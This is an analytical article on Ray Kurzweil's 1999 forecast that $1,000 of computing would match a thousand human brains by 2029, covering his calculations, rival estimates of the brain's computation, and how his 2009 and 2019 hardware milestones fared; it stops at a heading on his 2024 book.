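# Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that $1,000 of computing would equal a thousand human brains by 2029

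## What Kurzweil forecast for 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a "$1,000 unit of computation (in circa-1999 dollars)" would have "the computing capacity of approximately 1,000 human brains". The forecast is the first sentence of the book's eleventh chapter, "2029". Kurzweil put the capacity of one brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second by multiplying an estimated number of connections between neurons by an estimated speed for each. A thousand brains then come to 2 × 10^19 calculations per second.

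Kurzweil is an American inventor whose companies had built a reading machine for the blind, a music synthesizer and speech-recognition software. Viking published the book in January 1999. Its last part has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, all written in the present tense. In each chapter Kurzweil, speaking from 1999, talks with Molly, a fictional woman living in that year. He tells her in the 2029 chapter that this part is more fun to write because there are fewer references to look up. The chapter has only two endnotes, and neither explains how he arrived at the figure of a thousand brains. His reasoning is in chapter 6, "Building New Brains".

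### Units and trends

Kurzweil measured computing speed in calculations per second (cps), but he used "calculation" for more than one thing, so a cps figure means little without knowing which kind it counts. For the brain, he counted neural-connection calculations, the simple, repetitive operations that he took each connection between neurons to perform. For an ordinary personal computer, he started from instructions per second, which he considered less powerful than calculations, and a note to chapter 9 converts 300 billion instructions per second to about 100 billion cps. For supercomputers, he counted each teraflop as a trillion cps. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual modern measure, which counts arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. A FLOP/s figure also needs a stated precision, because chips run faster at lower precision,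 when they use fewer bits for each number.

The forecast concerns price-performance, the computing speed that a given sum of money buys, not the speed of the fastest machine. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match one human brain by about 2010, and the thousand brains of 2029 are remarkable only for their $1,000 price. That price is in 1999 dollars, so a buyer in 2029 may spend more to account for inflation.

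Kurzweil plotted 49 computing machines from 1900 to 1998 by the cps that $1,000 would buy. Each step on the vertical axis was a factor of ten, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The points came close to one, with a slight upward bend. This price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and, on his reading, every year by the late 1990s. Ten annual doublings multiply it by 1,024, which is how Kurzweil gets from one brain around 2020 to a thousand around 2030.

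Moore's law is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil derived a yearly doubling of computation from this by adding that smaller transistors also switch faster. Twice as many components running at twice the speed give four times the computation in two years, provided the work can be spread across all of them at once. Kurzweil thought this was possible in chips designed to imitate networks of neurons.

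Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end before 2029. He wrote that by 2020 the insulating layers in transistors would be a few atoms thick and further shrinking would fail. He expected growth to continue under his own law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially, with new methods taking over as old ones reach their limits. His main evidence for this in computing was the 49 machines, whose trend continued through four changes of technology, from mechanical calculators to electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. His candidates for the next technology included chips with many stacked layers, circuits made of carbon nanotubes, and computing with light or with DNA.

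So the last thousandfold gain, from one brain to a thousand, falls almost entirely after the date when Kurzweil thought the known method would reach its limit. The chart is decent evidence that computing had kept improving through such changes before, but it is no evidence of whether any particular successor would be ready on time or cheap.

### From 2009 to 2060

The 2029 figure is one entry in a series that runs through several chapters of the book.

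| Year | Computing capacity for $1,000 in 1999 dollars, unless another price is given | Place in the book |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About a trillion (10^12) cps, conventional and neural-connection calculations together | Chapter 9 |
| 2019 | One human brain (2 × 10^16 cps), for $4,000 | Chapter 10 |
| 2020 | One human brain | Chapter 6 |
| 2029 | 1,000 human brains (2 × 10^19 cps) | Chapter 11 |
| 2030 | The brains of "a small village" | Chapter 6 |
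| 2048 | The brains of the whole population of the United States | Chapter 6 |
| 2060 | A trillion human brains | Chapter 6 |

The entries from chapter 6 all follow from starting with one brain in 2020 and doubling every year. Ten doublings give 1,024 brains, a village. Twenty-eight give about 268 million, roughly the American population when Kurzweil was writing, and forty give about 1.1 trillion. At this rate, $1,000 of computing would equal a thousand brains in 2030, a year later than in the chapter on 2029, but Kurzweil allowed that he might be off by a year or two.

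The book gives two prices for computing equal to a single brain in 2019. Chapter 10 puts it at $4,000, while the table of contents and the time line at the back put it at $1,000. The endnotes support the higher price. They start from a 1997 neural computer that performed 2 billion neural-connection calculations per second for $2,000. After 22 yearly doublings, $4,000 would buy about 16 million billion per second, a little short of one brain.

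The series also seems to break between 2009 and 2019. Going from a trillion cps to 2 × 10^16 is a 20,000-fold increase, but ten yearly doublings supply only about a thousandfold. Part of the gap comes from the fourfold price, and the rest from a change in what Kurzweil counted. For 2009 he projected 4 trillion cps per $1,000 for a machine that did only neural-connection calculations, then assumed these would make up a quarter of the mix and settled on one trillion. For 2019 he counted neural-connection calculations alone. Anyone comparing real hardware with the series has to make the same switch, or the later entries will look far harder to reach than he meant.

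What the $1,000 buys also changes, from a "personal computer" in the 2009 chapter to a "computing device" in the 2019 chapter and a "unit of computation" in the 2029 chapter. Kurzweil gave no reason for the last phrase, but it suits the world he describes, in which people by 2019 no longer own one particular computer and computing is built into walls, furniture and clothing. The phrase leaves some room for argument about what would fulfil the forecast. A processor without the rest of the machine might qualify, but an hour's rent of a much larger system probably should not, because the $1,000 would then not reflect what the hardware costs. Kurzweil was clearer elsewhere. In chapter 6, "your personal computer" reaches the brain power of a village in 2030, and his Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine* has the average personal computer equalling 1,000 brains by 2029.

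### What surrounds the claim in the 2029 chapter

The chapter's first sentence makes the thousand-brain forecast, and its second says that more than 99 percent of the combined computing capacity of human brains and human-made machines is nonhuman. In an endnote, Kurzweil estimated the human total at 10^26 cps, from 10 billion people at about 10^16 cps each. He estimated the machine total at 10^28 cps, a hundred times as much, from a billion computers that each matched the $1,000 machine of the day at about 10^19 cps. The same calculation for 2019, with machines a thousand times weaker, gives them about a tenth of the human total. The 99 percent figure therefore depends on the thousand-brain forecast, combined with a guess about the number of computers that Kurzweil called very conservative. If the thousand-brain forecast falls far short, the 99 percent claim is likely to fail too.

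In Kurzweil's forecast, most of this nonhuman computing runs on massively parallel neural nets, which are networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that work simultaneously and learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Many of the nets copy designs found in the brain. Researchers have by then decoded "many—but less than a majority" of the brain's specialized regions, which number in the hundreds, more than they had expected twenty years earlier. Kurzweil also goes well beyond his first hardware claim by forecasting that microscopic robots, already common in industry by 2029, carry "microbrains" with the speed and capacity of a human brain.

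The rest of the chapter describes what machines can do and how people live with them. Computers have read all available literature and produce significant new knowledge with little or no human help. Hardly anyone works in farming, manufacturing or transport. Implants connect brains directly to computers and improve memory and reasoning. Human life expectancy is around 120 years. Machines claim to be conscious, and most people accept the claim.

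Kurzweil was more guarded about intelligence itself than summaries of his forecasts tend to be. He wrote that computers in 2029 "appear to be passing" forms of the Turing test that human and nonhuman authorities consider valid. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a computer and a person, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil still expected controversy over the results and over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence "in all of its diversity".

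### Capacity and intelligence

None of these statements about ability follows from the chapter's first sentence, which relates a price to an estimate of how much a brain computes. One could check that sentence using hardware prices and specifications and a theory of neurons, without running a computer. It could come true even if computers remained unintelligent. Machines could also match people at most tasks on hardware that costs far more than $1,000, or with far less computation than Kurzweil attributed to the brain, without bringing the price forecast any closer to coming true.

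Kurzweil himself distinguished computing capacity from intelligence. In the prologue, he warned that reaching the brain's capacity "will not automatically result in computers matching the flexibility of human intelligence", and called the software of intelligence "equally important". In chapter 6, he named three things that an intelligent machine needs: methods, such as searching through possible moves, training networks, or letting competing designs evolve; knowledge, most of which the machine can learn for itself; and computation. In Partisan Review (2000), he described raw capacity as a necessary but not sufficient ingredient for recreating human intelligence, and he used nearly the same words in *One Half an Argument*, an essay for the website Edge.

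Kurzweil's dates put about twenty years between the first computer with a brain's capacity and the first with a fair claim to a human mind. In the book, supercomputers reach the capacity of a brain in 2009, but computers still fail the Turing test. A $4,000 device has that capacity in 2019, when there are reports of computers passing the test, but these do not satisfy knowledgeable observers. Molly, who serves as a judge that year, needs about twenty minutes to identify the machine. The passes do not look valid until 2029. Kurzweil also estimated that the idle computers on the Internet in the late 1990s together had more capacity than one brain, although nobody thought the Internet had a human mind.

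Kurzweil still expected machines to become more capable as their computing capacity grew. The first reason he gave for why the computers of 1999 could not summarize a film or tie a shoelace was that they were about a million times simpler than the brain, and he thought that more complex machines would come to understand abstractions and subtleties. The thousand-brain forecast therefore matters to his larger argument, in which hardware becomes so plentiful that only the software remains to be found.

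Kurzweil expected engineers to develop the software by reverse engineering the brain. The crudest method he described, in chapter 6, was to freeze the brain of someone who had just died, scan a very thin slice to record each neuron and connection, scrape the slice away, scan the next, and assemble the images into a three-dimensional map. Scanners that work on living brains would follow as their resolution improved. Because the wiring within a region repeats, researchers would need to map only a small part of each region to learn how it worked. They could then refine its methods and run them on much faster electronics. He cited a Synaptics vision chip that already imitated the first stages of sight in mammals. He expected copying a particular person's brain, connection by connection, to be a separate, harder project that would come later.

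This plan fits awkwardly with the 2029 chapter, where computers seem to pass the Turing test even though more than half of the regions are still undecoded. Kurzweil did not explain the mismatch. The most likely reading is that training makes up for the undecoded regions, since he also expected neural nets to gain most of their knowledge by reading and by exposure to the world.

By Kurzweil's account, the dispute over the book shifted from hardware to software within about three years. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he recalled much controversy over whether computers would ever have the capacity to emulate a brain. He said far fewer people still questioned this, though some continued to doubt that the software would come. His own estimates offer a reason for that doubt. In the essay for Edge, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years,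 while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. Over a decade, programmers would become roughly three times as productive, while the hardware for the same work would cost about a thousandth as much.

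## How Kurzweil calculated a thousand brains

Kurzweil built the forecast from two estimates in chapter 6, one of how much a brain computes and one of how fast the hardware would get cheaper. For the brain, he multiplied three numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 cps

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 100 trillion (10^14) connections. Kurzweil treated each one as a processor working at the same time as all the others. A single connection is much slower than a chip, so nearly all of the brain's capacity in this estimate comes from the number of connections. He assumed that a connection needs five milliseconds, on average, before it can calculate again, which gives 200 calculations per second.

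### From the chips of 1997 to 2029

Kurzweil based his hardware estimate on a $2,000 neural computer from 1997, whose chips performed 2 × 10^9 neural-connection calculations per second (cps). He assumed that the speed available at that price would double every year. After 23 doublings, an increase of 8.4 million times, the chips would reach 1.7 × 10^16 cps in 2020, which he rounded to one human brain. Ten more doublings would multiply that by 1,024.

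The forecast is for $1,000, but the chips cost $2,000, and halving the budget delays the result by one doubling, or a year. Rounding 1.7 up to 2 overstates the result by another quarter of a doubling, and ten doublings after 2020 end in 2030, not 2029. With all three errors corrected, the same chips and the same growth give about 215 brains for $1,000 in 2029 and a thousand early in 2031. Two years is a small error in a thirty-year forecast, but with yearly doubling it changes the 2029 figure almost fivefold.

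### Why a doubling every year

The yearly doubling came partly from Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines, in which the doubling time had shortened from three years to one. For each machine, he converted the time it took to do one addition into calculations per second (cps), then divided by its price in 1998 dollars. A Pentium II computer from 1998 took five billionths of a second per addition, or 200 million cps, and cost $1,500, which gives 133 million cps per $1,000. The earliest entry is the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. Kurzweil dated it to 1900, when he thought its technology had become feasible. From the Analytical Engine to the Pentium II, cps per $1,000 grows about 20 trillionfold.

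The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the machines could have bent several times, so its nearly straight course is good evidence for a century of exponential growth. It is much weaker evidence for a doubling every year, because only the last few points show that pace. Price-performance doubled about every eleven and a half months from a 1993 Pentium computer to the 1998 Pentium II, but about every nineteen months from the 1982 IBM PC to the same Pentium II. If the neural-net chips of 1997 had improved at the nineteen-month pace, $1,000 in 2029 would buy about a twentieth of a brain.

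The choice of machines may also have made the line steeper. The earlier entries include mainframes and a Cray supercomputer, which in 1977 delivered about a seventh as many cps per dollar as the Apple II. From 1982 on, every entry is a personal computer.

Kurzweil also argued from Moore's law that chips gain both more components and faster ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected this pace too. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he put the doubling time at two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. By 2009 he had pushed back his own forecast, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. But the researcher Katja Grace (2015) knew of no evidence of such a slowdown.

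Kurzweil also had to account for the end of Moore's law, which was expected by 2020. He relied mainly on one possible successor, stacked chips. His Scientific American article describes computing cubes, already being designed, with thousands of layers of circuits instead of one.

Kurzweil had some reason for confidence, because chips had passed predicted limits before. Moravec recounts that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips measured about three thousandths of a millimetre, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were near their limit. Manufacturers switched to light of shorter wavelength, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Some of these solutions had already existed in laboratories for years.

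But stacking layers improves price-performance only if each extra layer costs less than another chip. For stacking alone to supply the gain from one brain to a thousand, manufacturers would have to sell about a thousand layers for the price of one. Kurzweil's trend line gave no reason to expect that of stacking in particular.

### Personal computers and memory

Kurzweil used two other baselines in the same chapter, and both give far fewer brains. One was an ordinary personal computer, which he put at 1.5 × 10^8 cps in 1998. Doubling that every year for 27 years gives one brain in 2025. The other was memory. He estimated the brain's memory at 10^15 bits, or ten for each connection. In 1998, $1,000 bought 5 × 10^9 bits, and he expected that amount to double every 18 months. Seventeen doublings leave it about a third short of the brain's memory in 2023, which he counted as reaching it.

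The figures for 2029 in the last column are not Kurzweil's. They extend each of his baselines at his own doubling time.

| Baseline | Starting point | Doubling time | One brain for $1,000 | Brains for $1,000 in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-net chips | 2 × 10^9 neural-connection calculations per second for $2,000 in 1997 | 12 months | 2020 (2021 if corrected for price) | About 215 |
| Personal computer | 1.5 × 10^8 cps in 1998 | 12 months | 2025 | 16 |
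| Memory | 5 × 10^9 bits for $1,000 in 1998 | 18 months | 2023 | About 10 |

At these rates, the personal computer reaches a thousand brains in 2035, and memory does so in about 2039.

Kurzweil had a sensible reason to prefer the neural-net chips, since a chip that does only neural-connection calculations can do more of them for the money. He acknowledged in an endnote that a 1998 personal computer needed several of its own calculations to imitate one neural-connection calculation, but he expected computers to be optimized for this work by 2020. The table's figure of 16 brains already relies on that assumption. Still, the headline forecast rests on the most favourable of his three baselines, even where he applied it to personal computers.

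The memory baseline is a more serious problem, because a brain-like machine has to store the strength of every connection as well as do calculations. A computer with the speed of a thousand brains and the memory of ten could run ten simulated brains at a hundred times normal speed, but not a thousand different ones. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recounts how the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths. His program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step instead. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, name memory capacity and the speed of links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw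 processing power.

### Other estimates of the brain's computation

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power without counting connections, and his figure was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

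The last step is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per unit of volume as the retina, and that programs can imitate it just as efficiently. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the capacity Moravec estimated for a human brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. On Kurzweil's estimate, the fraction would be about one in 7,000. Nobody knows the real fraction, so the match does little to decide between the two estimates.

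The two men also measured different things. Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do what the brain does, and said his figure was probably too low to simulate individual neurons. Kurzweil counted what he took to be the brain's own operations.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. His main method resembles Kurzweil's, but it counts the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send through their connections:

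10^14 to 10^15 connections × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 floating-point operations per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low end assumes that each spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high end allows for more complicated chemistry. Carlsmith also considered what makes neurons fire and how they learn, and still found the range plausible. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

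Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 falls inside this range, but this may be partly because his errors cancel out. Carlsmith thought that many earlier estimates, including Kurzweil's, assumed that neurons fire far more often than they do. He cited a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, based on the energy that spikes use. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13, they would use more than the entire body, so they could not average 200.

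Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection makes more sense as the rate at which a simulation updates every connection, whether or not a spike arrives. Some simulations work this way, and updating each connection every millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Kurzweil also used the low end of the usual range for connections per neuron and counted only one calculation at a time for each connection. Both choices lower his estimate.

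Other estimates close to Kurzweil's support it less than they appear to, because many of them use the same formula with different guesses for the number of connections and the firing rate. Carlsmith points out that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

Work on single neurons challenges this approach most directly. Kurzweil's estimate works out to 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial neural network needed seven layers to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would fire. Carlsmith estimates that this network and similar ones for cells in the retina take 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. For 100 billion neurons, that is 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s, or 50 to 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

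This probably overstates what a brain requires. A large network that imitates a neuron shows that so much computing is enough, but a simpler program might also work. In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed neuron model with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear step. Carlsmith gave little weight to the high estimates from the retina. Those estimates still leave open the possibility that a connection is too small a unit to capture what a neuron does.

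The research project AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* gives a range of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), which for a brain means spikes passing along connections. Its *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts this using eight supercomputers, which performed roughly 500 floating-point operations for every edge they traversed. If brains have the same ratio, one brain performs 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

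Kurzweil's figure fits here too, but the fit depends mostly on the conversion factor of 500. The spike count is close to Carlsmith's. The factor reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether it applies to brains.

Estimates for copying a brain's internal workings are much higher. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Including the detailed electrical behaviour of its cells would take 10^22, and including their chemistry 10^25. The highest figure may be more than necessary, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. From this limit, Sandberg later calculated that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. A simulation can still need more, since it may use many operations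 on molecular details that don't affect what the brain computes.

The next table shows how many brains the forecast's 2 × 10^19 cps would equal under each estimate. It treats an instruction, a floating-point operation and a neural-connection calculation as equivalent, which is only roughly fair.

| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Brains in 2 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 200,000 |
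| Carlsmith, speed more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 20,000 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 2 million to 200 |
| Kurzweil in 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 1,000 |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 | About 2,200 to 60 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 20 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behaviour | 10^22 | 0.002 |

Recent work has not narrowed this down much. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a central question, which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs, is still unresolved. Writers who need a single number still choose one near Kurzweil's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 with a hundredfold spread, and treats it as a rough yardstick rather than a claim that that much computing would reproduce a mind.

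### Rothstein's objection

In Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein said Kurzweil's book had persuaded him to rethink how technology changes, but suggested that the brain might be "many orders of magnitude more intricate" than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that he already used one of the higher estimates, and that recent experiments in recreating biological neurons supported it. He added that an error would hardly matter. If he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, the forecast would be delayed by nine years; a factor of a million would delay it by seventeen, and a billion by twenty-six.

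The delay in Kurzweil's reply equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to make up the error. A factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, a million about twenty and a billion about thirty. His answers therefore imply a doubling time of ten or eleven months, slightly shorter than the year he used in the book and consistent with his belief that the rate of growth was increasing.

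If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, underestimating the brain a thousandfold delays the forecast by twenty years instead of nine, and underestimating it a billionfold delays it by sixty. Slower growth would also delay the original forecast even if Kurzweil's estimate of the brain were right. If 10^15 cps is enough to match a brain, his estimate was 20 times too high, and $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a thousand brains about four years early with yearly doubling, or nearly nine years early with doubling every two years.

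Kurzweil's reply also depends on continued growth. To make up a thousandfold error in nine years, hardware would have to keep improving at his pace until 2038, almost two decades after he expected Moore's law to end. Rothstein also doubted whether a machine could ever reproduce something as complex as a brain, and the reply doesn't resolve that doubt because more doublings would supply the capacity but not the software.

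## How the forecast was restated and its earlier milestones judged, 2000 to 2024

Kurzweil repeated the thousand-brain forecast for years after the book came out, sometimes changing the date or his estimate of a brain's computing power. In 2000 he expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computation in about 2020 and a thousand brains' worth by 2030. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gave the same dates and still put one brain at 2 × 10^16 cps, but its formula for the growth of computing leads to later dates.

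### The 2001 formula

The formula gives the logarithm of the speed that $1,000 buys, meaning the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it:

log10(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 1900, the right-hand side is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second. For 2000, it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The logarithm rises by more each year, whereas under steady exponential growth it would rise by the same amount. The doubling time therefore shrinks from more than 14 months in 2000 to about 10 months in 2029. Kurzweil wrote of his chart of 49 machines, "I didn't get a straight line," and called this pattern double exponential growth.

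His explanation assumed that computing speed per dollar is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that faster computers help them learn more. Speed and knowledge then increase each other and grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge builds up faster and the growth rate itself rises. The essay's algebra doesn't quite produce this result, because its exponent grows only with the square of time. Kurzweil gave a correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

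Neither version explains the numbers 6, 3.4 and 11, which Kurzweil chose to fit twentieth-century machines. The model also assumes that each addition to knowledge raises speed by the same amount. If improvements become harder to find, growth could slow even as knowledge and spending increase.

Kurzweil used the formula to estimate that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in about 2023. He didn't use it to date a thousand brains. Extending the formula to later years, a calculation not in the essay, gives about 1.2 × 10^18 cps for $1,000 in 2029, or about 60 brains. The result is about 140 brains in 2030, the year he gave for a thousand, and doesn't reach a thousand (2 × 10^19 cps) until 2032.

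These results rest on a generous way of counting. Kurzweil assumed neural-connection calculations for every year from 2000 on and estimated that they were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, a gain equal to about six years of progress. Even so, the curve he had two years after publishing the book contradicted one of its main milestones. The formula gives only 5.5 × 10^14 cps for $1,000 in 2019, a thirty-sixth of a brain, and about a ninth of a brain for the $4,000 in the book's chapter on 2019.

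### A smaller brain and a larger one

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil gave two figures for the brain. He estimated that 10^16 cps would be enough for functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. Simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take far more:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 cps

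The last factor accounts for nearly all of the difference. In 1999 Kurzweil counted each event at a connection as one calculation, but here he counted it as a thousand. The 2 × 10^19 cps he had forecast for 2029 would equal two brains at this estimate of 10^19 cps per brain, or two thousand at the lower estimate of 10^16.

Kurzweil based his dates on the lower estimate of the brain's computing capacity but kept both his formula and 2023 as the year $1,000 of computing would equal one brain. Halving the estimate should have made that date earlier, though only by about eleven months at the formula's pace. With the lower estimate, the formula predicts that $1,000 of computing will equal about 120 brains in 2029 and a thousand in 2031.

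The main text of the 2005 book seems to have been more cautious than its appendix. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, $1,000 buys about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s. That equals only ten brains, a level the appendix's formula reaches by about the end of 2025. Yet in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (2007), Kurzweil said that $1,000 of computation in 2029 would be a thousand times more powerful than 10^16 cps. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* puts the thousand brains in 2030 again.

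The forecast date hardly changed, although the calculations that might have supported it differed by a factor of a hundred. The 2007 version is the same as the 1999 forecast, except that it halves the estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

### A trillion calculations per second in 2009

The book's first milestone was a $1,000 personal computer performing about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Kurzweil rated this prediction "Correct" in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He budgeted up to $100 for the motherboard, $300 for the other parts and up to $600 for a graphics card. Nvidia's GTX280 card, at about $500, had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, and ATI's 4870X2 reached 2 trillion for about the same price.

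Whether the 2009 milestone was met depends on counting the graphics chip. A typical four-core desktop processor of 2009 had a peak of less than 0.1 trillion FLOP/s, so a computer without a separate graphics card would have fallen short by a factor of ten or more. Peak speeds also overstate performance in practice. A graphics chip approaches its peak only when the work divides into many similar operations, and most software of the time ran on the main processor.

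Still, the rating looks fair. Kurzweil's forecast was about what $1,000 could buy, not what most people bought, and he had always had highly parallel arithmetic in mind. He also gave the price in 1999 dollars, so a buyer in 2009 could spend nearly $1,300.

Kurzweil judged two other predictions more leniently. He had expected supercomputers to match the capacity of a brain, which he put at 20 petaflops (2 × 10^16 FLOP/s), by 2009. The IBM machine he cited, Roadrunner, ran at just over 1 petaflop. He rated the prediction "Essentially correct" because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine that would begin operating in 2012. He had also expected idle computers on the Internet to be combined into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain. He rated that "Correct", although the largest such project, Folding@home, ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of his figure for a brain.

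Kurzweil counted 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong reported a much lower score from independent volunteers. He divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in random order. Nine people made 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false, and rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

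The rules explain some of the gap. Armstrong allowed two extra years, until the end of 2011, but told the volunteers to interpret ambiguous wording as a reader in 1999 would have, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Such a reader might well have thought of the main processor when Kurzweil wrote about a $1,000 personal computer, and a strict assessor could have marked him down on that basis. Armstrong's posts report totals and leave the ratings of individual statements in a data file, so the percentages don't show how the trillion-cps item was rated.

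Percentages like these also depend on how the assessor divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions, rather than 147, and called 89 of them entirely correct. A single hardware trend can determine whether several predictions are correct. A measured speed at a known price is better evidence about the price forecast than any of these totals.

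### One brain in 2019

Kurzweil remained confident about the next milestone, brain-level hardware. In the mid-2010s, SingularityHub reported him as saying that graphics chips might make it available around 2020, sooner than he had predicted. The article gave his original date as 2023, but that date came from the 2001 formula. His 1999 book had already given 2020.

The hardware of 2019 fell far short of the forecast. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) converts the book's $4,000 to about $6,000 in 2019 dollars and compares the forecast with Apple's iMac Pro. It estimates about 3 billion operations per second from the processor's clock speed, then cites 11 trillion FLOP/s for a version costing over $10,000. The second figure is much higher because it is the speed of the graphics chip. Even 11 trillion is less than a thousandth of the forecast 2 × 10^16.

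Spending the whole $6,000 on graphics cards would have bought more computing, but still far less than a brain's worth. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a leading consumer card of 2019, cost about $1,200 and had a peak of roughly 13 trillion FLOP/s at single precision, which uses 32 bits for each number. Five of them, without a computer to run them, would have supplied about a three-hundredth of a brain. At 16 bits, the card's special circuits for neural networks reached about 110 trillion FLOP/s, which raises the total to about a thirty-sixth. Whether the 2009 forecast came true depends on whether graphics chips are counted, but the 2019 forecast fails either way.

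The main reason is that price-performance grew much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, with data up to 2017, found that single-precision FLOP/s per dollar were improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. At the slower rate, price-performance doubles every three to five years and grows four- to tenfold in a decade, whereas doubling every year would have multiplied it by about a thousand.

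Armstrong repeated his exercise for 2019, and Kurzweil did worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) collected 3,078 ratings of 105 statements from 34 people, and more than half were "False", the lowest rating. This time he allowed no extra years and told assessors to follow their intuition where the wording was ambiguous. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, all rated "False" and all about virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls. The statement about the price of computing equal to a human brain was not among the five, so at least one assessor must have rated it something other than "False".

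A reader commenting on Armstrong's earlier post in 2020 noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware would change, for example by expecting chips made of carbon nanotubes, while his forecasts about software held up better. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use, though only in the previous few years. This is some evidence against the view that software would lag behind cheap hardware, since in these areas programs reached the forecast abilities even though computing had not become as cheap as forecast.

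### The 2024 book

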